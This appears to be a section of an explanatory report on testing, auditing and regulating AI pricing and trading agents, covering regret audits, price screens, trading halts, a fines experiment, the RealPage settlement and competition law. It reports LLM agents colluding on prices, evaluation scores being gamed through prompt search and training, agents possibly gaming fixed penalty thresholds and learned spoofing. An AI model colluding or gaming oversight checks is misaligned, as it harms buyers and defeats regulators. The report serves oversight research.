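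A simulated customer who never gets annoyed is also unlikely to leave, so simulations may be least accurate on the measures that matter most for market-level harm, such as failed trades and exits. A shop could check this by having a few dozen people play the buyers in some of the runs. The problem is smaller for a posted price, because past sales show roughly how many people buy at each price the shop has tried.

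Nobody can test an agent against rivals that don't exist yet. Adding another model to the test helps, but results with one model don't reliably predict results with another. In Cahyono's experiments, collusion returned in 12 of 15 runs when a DeepSeek agent joined an experienced GPT-6-Luna agent, but in only 6 of 15 when a Gemini agent joined instead. Testers can at least include an opponent that learns during the run and tries to exploit the agent.

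Rare failures are hard to find by simulating ordinary trading days. If an agent causes no crash in 20 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per run at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a crash. Finding a crash that happens once in several years of trading would take far more. Testers can use fewer runs by creating dangerous conditions on purpose, for example by removing most of the buyers halfway through a run. Such a test could have shown how the selling program in the Flash Crash behaved when buyers disappeared, but only if the tester had thought of that possibility.

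A test also becomes less informative when people optimise for it. If a bad prompt has a 20% chance of passing by luck, a firm that tries ten such prompts has an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes. Automatic prompt optimisation, which Tian used to pursue profit, could try hundreds. Training adds a problem besides luck, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to test scores as much as to profit targets. An agent trained to optimise hard for the Economic Alignment Score has no reason to protect buyers' gains, which The Crash leaves out of the score. One precaution is to keep some markets and measures out of development and use them only once, for the final test.

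### What a pass justifies

Passing a test supports a narrow claim, for example that this model, with this instruction and memory, kept prices close to the competitive level against these rivals. If the vendor updates the model or the shop rewrites the instruction, the agent needs retesting. The result also does not apply to a market where most sellers have adopted the agent, unless the tester simulated one.

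Comparisons between simulated results are more reliable than the absolute results. If the "protect margins" wording leads to higher prices than the original wording in every simulated market, it will probably do so in the real one, because the simulation's flaws affect both wordings. The exact simulated price is much less likely to match the real one. A failure is more informative than a pass, because one clear failure shows that the agent can cause the harm, while a pass may mean that the test never created the conditions that lead to it.

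If an agent passes a test with simulated customers, a shop could reasonably run a small trial with real ones. It could let the agent price a random selection of products under a price ceiling, keep pricing the rest by hand, and compare sales, returns and complaints. The trial would reveal little about how rivals' agents respond once they detect the new prices, so the shop would still need regret audits and other checks on live prices.

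## Auditing and supervising markets that agents use

Outsiders such as competition authorities and marketplace operators rarely know an agent's instructions, so once it is trading they have to judge it mainly from market data. They can often observe its prices and may be able to obtain records of its sales or orders. For example, they can use such data to check whether a seller keeps passing up easy profit.

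### The regret audit

A seller's *regret* is the extra profit she would have made with the best alternative pricing rule, judged in hindsight. The table shows each shop's regret in the earlier market, where the number of units buyers want is 10 minus the price and each unit costs the shop 2. The two shops always charge the same whole-number price.

| Both charge | Profit per shop | Best alternative | Profit from it | Regret |
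|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | none | – | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 7 |

When both shops charge 6, either could nearly double its profit for a period by charging 5. If a shop still charges 6 after thousands of periods, something other than short-term profit must be keeping its price high, such as the threat of a price war or a program that never learned to undercut.

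Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, turn this idea into an audit. For each period, the auditor needs the price, the number of units sold, and the probabilities with which the program chose among its possible prices. She doesn't need its source code or its rivals' prices. She then calculates:

regret = the largest average of [profit at *σ*(*p*) − profit at *p*] that any rule *σ* achieves

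Here *p* is the price in a given period, and *σ* is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as replacing every 6 with a 5. This is the swap regret described earlier. An easier standard would compare the seller's prices only with the best single price. But *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that two sellers can both meet that standard while charging high prices in a substantial share of periods.

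The auditor uses the program's random price choices to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose a program charges a price of 5 in a random 10% of 1,000 periods and sells 500 units in those periods. The auditor multiplies by 10 to estimate that it would have sold 5,000 units, or 5 units per period, if it had always charged 5. If a shop instead charged 5 only on quiet days, the estimate would understate what it could gain from that price.

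The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost either, so she tries every cost in a plausible range. The seller passes if regret is close to zero at any of them, which means its prices would be competitive for at least one plausible cost. The result applies to one stretch of trading, not to the program itself. A seller who flipped a coin to decide between running a collusive program and a competitive one would pass if the coin landed on the competitive one.

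### When the audit gets it wrong

The first version of the audit required a program to charge every possible price occasionally. The refined version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried, so an honest seller can fail.

Suppose both shops charge 3 and one has never tried another price. That shop's true regret is zero, but the auditor knows only that it would not sell more than its current 3.5 units at a higher price. She must allow that it might still sell 3.5 units at a price of 10, for a profit of 28. The shop can clear itself by charging 4 in a few periods. It will sell nothing at that price, so the auditor will know that it would also sell nothing at any higher price.

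A pricing program can also fail an audit because bad design makes it miss profit. The refined paper argues that good pricing programs are easy to obtain, so a firm has little legitimate reason to use a bad one.

The audit can also require a lot of data. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, and could charge 0.60 and 0.66 if they colluded. The first seller's regret at the collusive prices is only about 4% of her profit. To detect such a small gap reliably, an auditor would need roughly 4,500 customers who saw the lower price, or 450,000 customers in total if the program showed that price to 1% of them. The audit is therefore best suited to busy online markets.

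A harmful seller can pass the audit by appearing to have high costs. If the shop charging 6 had a cost of 5 instead of 2, cutting its price to 5 would earn it nothing, so its regret would be zero. In this market, any cost above about 4.33 makes a price of 6 look competitive. The refined paper found the same weakness with simulated Q-learning sellers, which failed when the auditor used a narrow range of costs around their true cost and passed when the range extended far above it. An authority can narrow the range by investigating the industry's costs. It could also require pricing software to record the costs sellers enter.

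The audit also won't detect harm that involves no coordination. In the earlier example of a failed trade, the seller who asked 100 was charging her most profitable price, so she had no regret, even though a fifth of the available surplus was lost.

### Price screens

An authority with less data can use *screens*, statistical patterns that suggest where to investigate, such as unusually steady prices. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2006) found in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled.

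| Method | Data needed | Possible false alarm | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady prices | Prices over time | Identical sellers competing at cost | Erratic high prices |
| Changes in step | Dated prices or quantities | A rise in everyone's costs | High prices that never change |
| Concentration | Market shares | An efficient seller who wins customers | A cartel that shares sales equally |
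| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities | A seller who never experiments | A seller with inflated costs |

The steady-price screen would flag the Claude sellers in Lee's experiment but probably miss the GPT sellers, whose erratic prices did more damage.

Procurement auctions allow a stricter test, because the organiser has every bid. The refined paper describes a method by Chassang and colleagues (2022) that checks whether a bidder could have earned more by changing all its bids by the same proportion. Unlike the regret audit, this method allows the bidder's cost to vary between auctions.

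### Safeguards in financial markets

Automated trading can cause serious damage within minutes, so financial regulators rely on safeguards that act before or during a disturbance. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in 2018, requires firms to test that a trading algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. Firms must also limit the price and size of orders and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. They must check that their systems can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. The UK kept these requirements when it left the EU.

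In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital. The CFTC proposed detailed testing rules for futures traders in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

The selling program in the Flash Crash sold in small pieces, so a size limit on each order would not have stopped it. A trading halt could have helped by giving buyers time to return. American exchanges now stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Indices were down by about 9% at the lowest point of the crash, so the first halt would have applied. Separate limits keep each share's price within a band around its recent average, which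 would have blocked the trades at prices 60% away from recent levels.

Halts can also make traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China began halting trading when the market fell by 5% and again at 7%. Falling prices triggered both halts on two of the first four days, and the authorities then abandoned the scheme.

Supervisors also test how firms' reactions combine. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked roughly 50 financial firms how they would respond to the same market shock, then studied the combined effect. This approach can reveal harm from decisions that each make sense alone. When firms use learning programs, the supervisor might need to run those programs, because their owners may not know how the programs would respond. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that market stress is profitable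 and act to make it more likely.

These safeguards address sudden disorder. Speculators that learn to trade less on what they know would break no order limit and trigger no halt.

### Automatic fines compared with a written ban

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with automatic penalties. They simulated *Cournot competition*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Two language-model firms could each make two products. They based the market on an earlier study, in which each product's price was 100 minus half the units made. In one version of that market, one firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

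In that version, both products would sell for 63.33 if the firms competed. If each firm made only the product it could make more cheaply, both prices could rise to 70, and each firm's profit would rise from 1,444 to 1,800 per round. Economists call this arrangement *market division*.

Some firms in the experiment had no rules, and others had a written policy in their prompts that forbade collusion and market division. A third group operated under a *governance graph*, a public document that listed each firm's possible states (active, warned, fined, suspended), the evidence that would move it between them, and how it could return to good standing. A separate program checked for market concentration, specialisation, synchronised changes and unusually similar output. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and every firm received a notice of its status each round.

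| Result (90 runs each) | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity of collusion (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average severity rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. The governance graph reduced severity in all six model combinations tested.

A fine deters a profit-seeking firm from colluding if the fine times the chance of paying it is at least the gain from colluding. In the example, that gain is 356 per round. A fine of 35% of 1,800 is 630, which is enough only if the firm expects to pay at least 56% of the time. A fine of the full 1,800 is enough if the firm expects to pay about 20% of the time.

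The threat of fines alone was not enough in most runs. The system issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The notices also included guidance on how to recover, so some firms may have been following that advice as well as trying to avoid fines.

A bigger limitation is that the severity score measures how much firms specialise and dominate a product, rather than what buyers pay. In the example, two firms that each made 30 units of both products would charge 70 and score 0. If each made 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, a split often seen in the earlier study, the score would be 4, but buyers would pay only 57.50, less than the competitive price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds, and that real markets have more firms and new entrants. Their experiment is good evidence that penalties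 changed these agents' behaviour more than an instruction did, but weaker evidence that buyers gained.

### The Poisoned Apple

Firms can also influence which rules a regulator chooses. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows how a firm could do this by releasing a technology that nobody ends up using.

One study used records of 13 language models playing bargaining, trading and persuasion games. From these it calculated which model each of two players, Alice and Bob, would choose to represent them under different market rules. In one example, the regulator chooses the rules that give the most equal outcome. At first these are the rules of "Market 4", which give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50.

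Alice then releases a new model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to "Market 8", which scores 0.990. Neither player uses the new model there, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46.

Alice doesn't need to deceive anyone, because she really would have used the model under the old rules. Her gain of 0.03 comes entirely from Bob, who loses 0.04, and the remaining 0.01 goes to neither of them.

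Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 such situations. In about a third of the cases where adding a model helped one player and hurt the other, neither player used the new model. The simulation added models without anyone choosing to release them, so this figure shows how often firms might have such an opportunity, not how often they would exploit it. Real regulators also can't recalculate the best rules after every release. But in the simulation, leaving the rules unchanged made the regulator's own measure worse in about 40% of cases.

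### The gap in competition law

American courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they punish firms for jointly keeping prices high. Hartline and colleagues recount that the Supreme Court described tacit collusion in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". So if two shops' programs separately learn to charge 6, their customers will probably have no claim.

The classic argument against banning parallel pricing comes from a 1988 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge. He agreed that such pricing was undesirable but thought courts had no workable remedy. A judge can't easily order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Firms also have innocent reasons to change prices together. Two petrol stations may both raise prices when wholesale costs rise, and a shop that matches its rival's discount helps buyers. If matching prices were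 illegal, a cautious shop might stop matching discounts.

The regret audit partly answers Breyer's objection. It treats rivals' prices as fixed, so a seller who doesn't cut her price because she fears retaliation will fail the audit. Requiring sellers to pass would amount to the order that he thought courts couldn't enforce. This is more practical for a program than for a person, because a program can record its choices and the probabilities behind them. The objection is still convincing for people who price by hand and for sellers with too few sales to audit.

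*AI and collusion* (2026), a warning published in March by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, explains that the ban on cartels applies only to an agreement or "concerted practice". But the authority can also investigate a whole market and remedy coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding. These investigations are slow, though they seem much better suited to learned coordination than the cartel ban is.

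The CMA advises firms to test how changes in wording affect a language model's prices and to consider adding explicit rules against collusion. The Cournot experiment suggests that such rules alone may not be enough. The CMA also offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Neither offer helps much when programs learn to coordinate by themselves, because there may be nobody who knows it is happening.

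Current investigations mostly concern shared data. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, the CMA opened a case on 2 March 2026 into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a tool from the data company CoStar. The European Commission has also said it has several algorithmic pricing investigations under way, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

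### Intent in manipulation law

Market manipulation law has a similar gap. American law defines *spoofing* as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. If a reinforcement learner learns by trial and error to place fake orders, prosecutors would probably have to show that a person intended or knowingly allowed it.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. The UK has a similar rule. These rules make it easier to act against a program that places fake orders. They probably don't help with speculators that learn to trade too cautiously, because their orders are genuine.

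### RealPage and the new pricing laws

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government alleged that RealPage used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleged that special rules in the software tended to push rents up. RealPage agreed to a settlement with these main terms:

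- When recommending a rent, the software may not use competitors' confidential data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Any limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set them individually.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

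RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement with the Department of Justice (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The settlement removes a way for landlords to pool private information, but it doesn't require competitive rents. The software can still use public data, which could include advertised rents. Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to keep prices high using little more than each other's past prices.

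Several American states have gone further. The table draws on National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* and *The Price Isn’t Right*.

| Place | What the law or bill restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, if part of an anticompetitive agreement or combined with coercion | In force since January 2026 |
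| New York | Rent software that uses data other than the landlord's own | Signed; RealPage was challenging it in early 2026 |
| Connecticut | Certain rent-setting software; separately, retail prices based on personal data | Enacted; the retail ban starts in July 2027 |
| Maryland | Dynamic or personal-data pricing by food retailers and delivery services | Enacted in April 2026 |
| US Congress | Sharing sensitive information through a pricing algorithm, which courts would presume to be an agreement | In committee in early 2026 |

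Brumfield (2026) points out in *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* that California's law covers public as well as private data about competitors. The law also bans coercing someone into following a shared algorithm's recommendations, though it doesn't define coercion. It probably still wouldn't cover two shops with separate programs and no agreement.

Laws on personal data are different because a single firm can break them without contact with competitors. Their effect on total surplus is less clear. In the failed-trade example, a seller who could tell buyers apart would have made every sale. Banning personal prices would protect buyers who would otherwise pay more, but it might price others out of the market.

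British regulators are still working out how existing law applies to personal agents. According to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*, four of the regulators published a joint statement on the subject on 30 October 2026.

### Records of private bargains

Anyone can collect prices from a shop's website, but when two agents negotiate by message, usually only the parties can see the offers, and the public may not learn the final price. A low price may also hide a bad term, such as the 60-day payment delay that cost a small manufacturer more than the retailer saved. Failed negotiations leave no sale to record.

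Records of completed deals would miss some of the most important harm, which occurs when worthwhile trades fail. To identify these failures, an auditor needs to know the most the buyer would have paid and the least the seller would have accepted. People often keep these limits in their heads, but they may write them into an agent's instructions. If both agents saved their limits, an auditor could count the failed negotiations in which the buyer's limit was higher than the seller's. This could make bargaining between agents easier to audit than bargaining between people.

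The records would have to be confidential, because competing sellers must not share the lowest prices they would accept. A company that held a database of those prices could become another RealPage. Principals might also leave their limits out of the instructions if they expected a regulator to read them.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues (2025) to give agents permanent cryptographic identities and record their activity in logs that nobody can alter. In financial markets, EU and UK firms already have to tell regulators which person or algorithm made an investment decision or carried out a trade. An identity would help a regulator connect thousands of small orders to one agent, or notice that apparently separate sellers all use the same software.

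Identifying an agent can't show whether it caused harm, and the identification has to cover the agent's owner too. Central records are also hard to keep when agents belong to different companies. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, citing Ko and colleagues (2025), note that the companies lack an authority they all trust and that privacy laws limit what they can pool.

Making the records public could do more harm than good. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They attribute the rise to firms seeing each other's previously secret discounts, which made undercutting less attractive. Pricing agents could use such data much faster than concrete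 firms did. Regulators should probably receive detailed records in confidence and publish only averages, after a delay.
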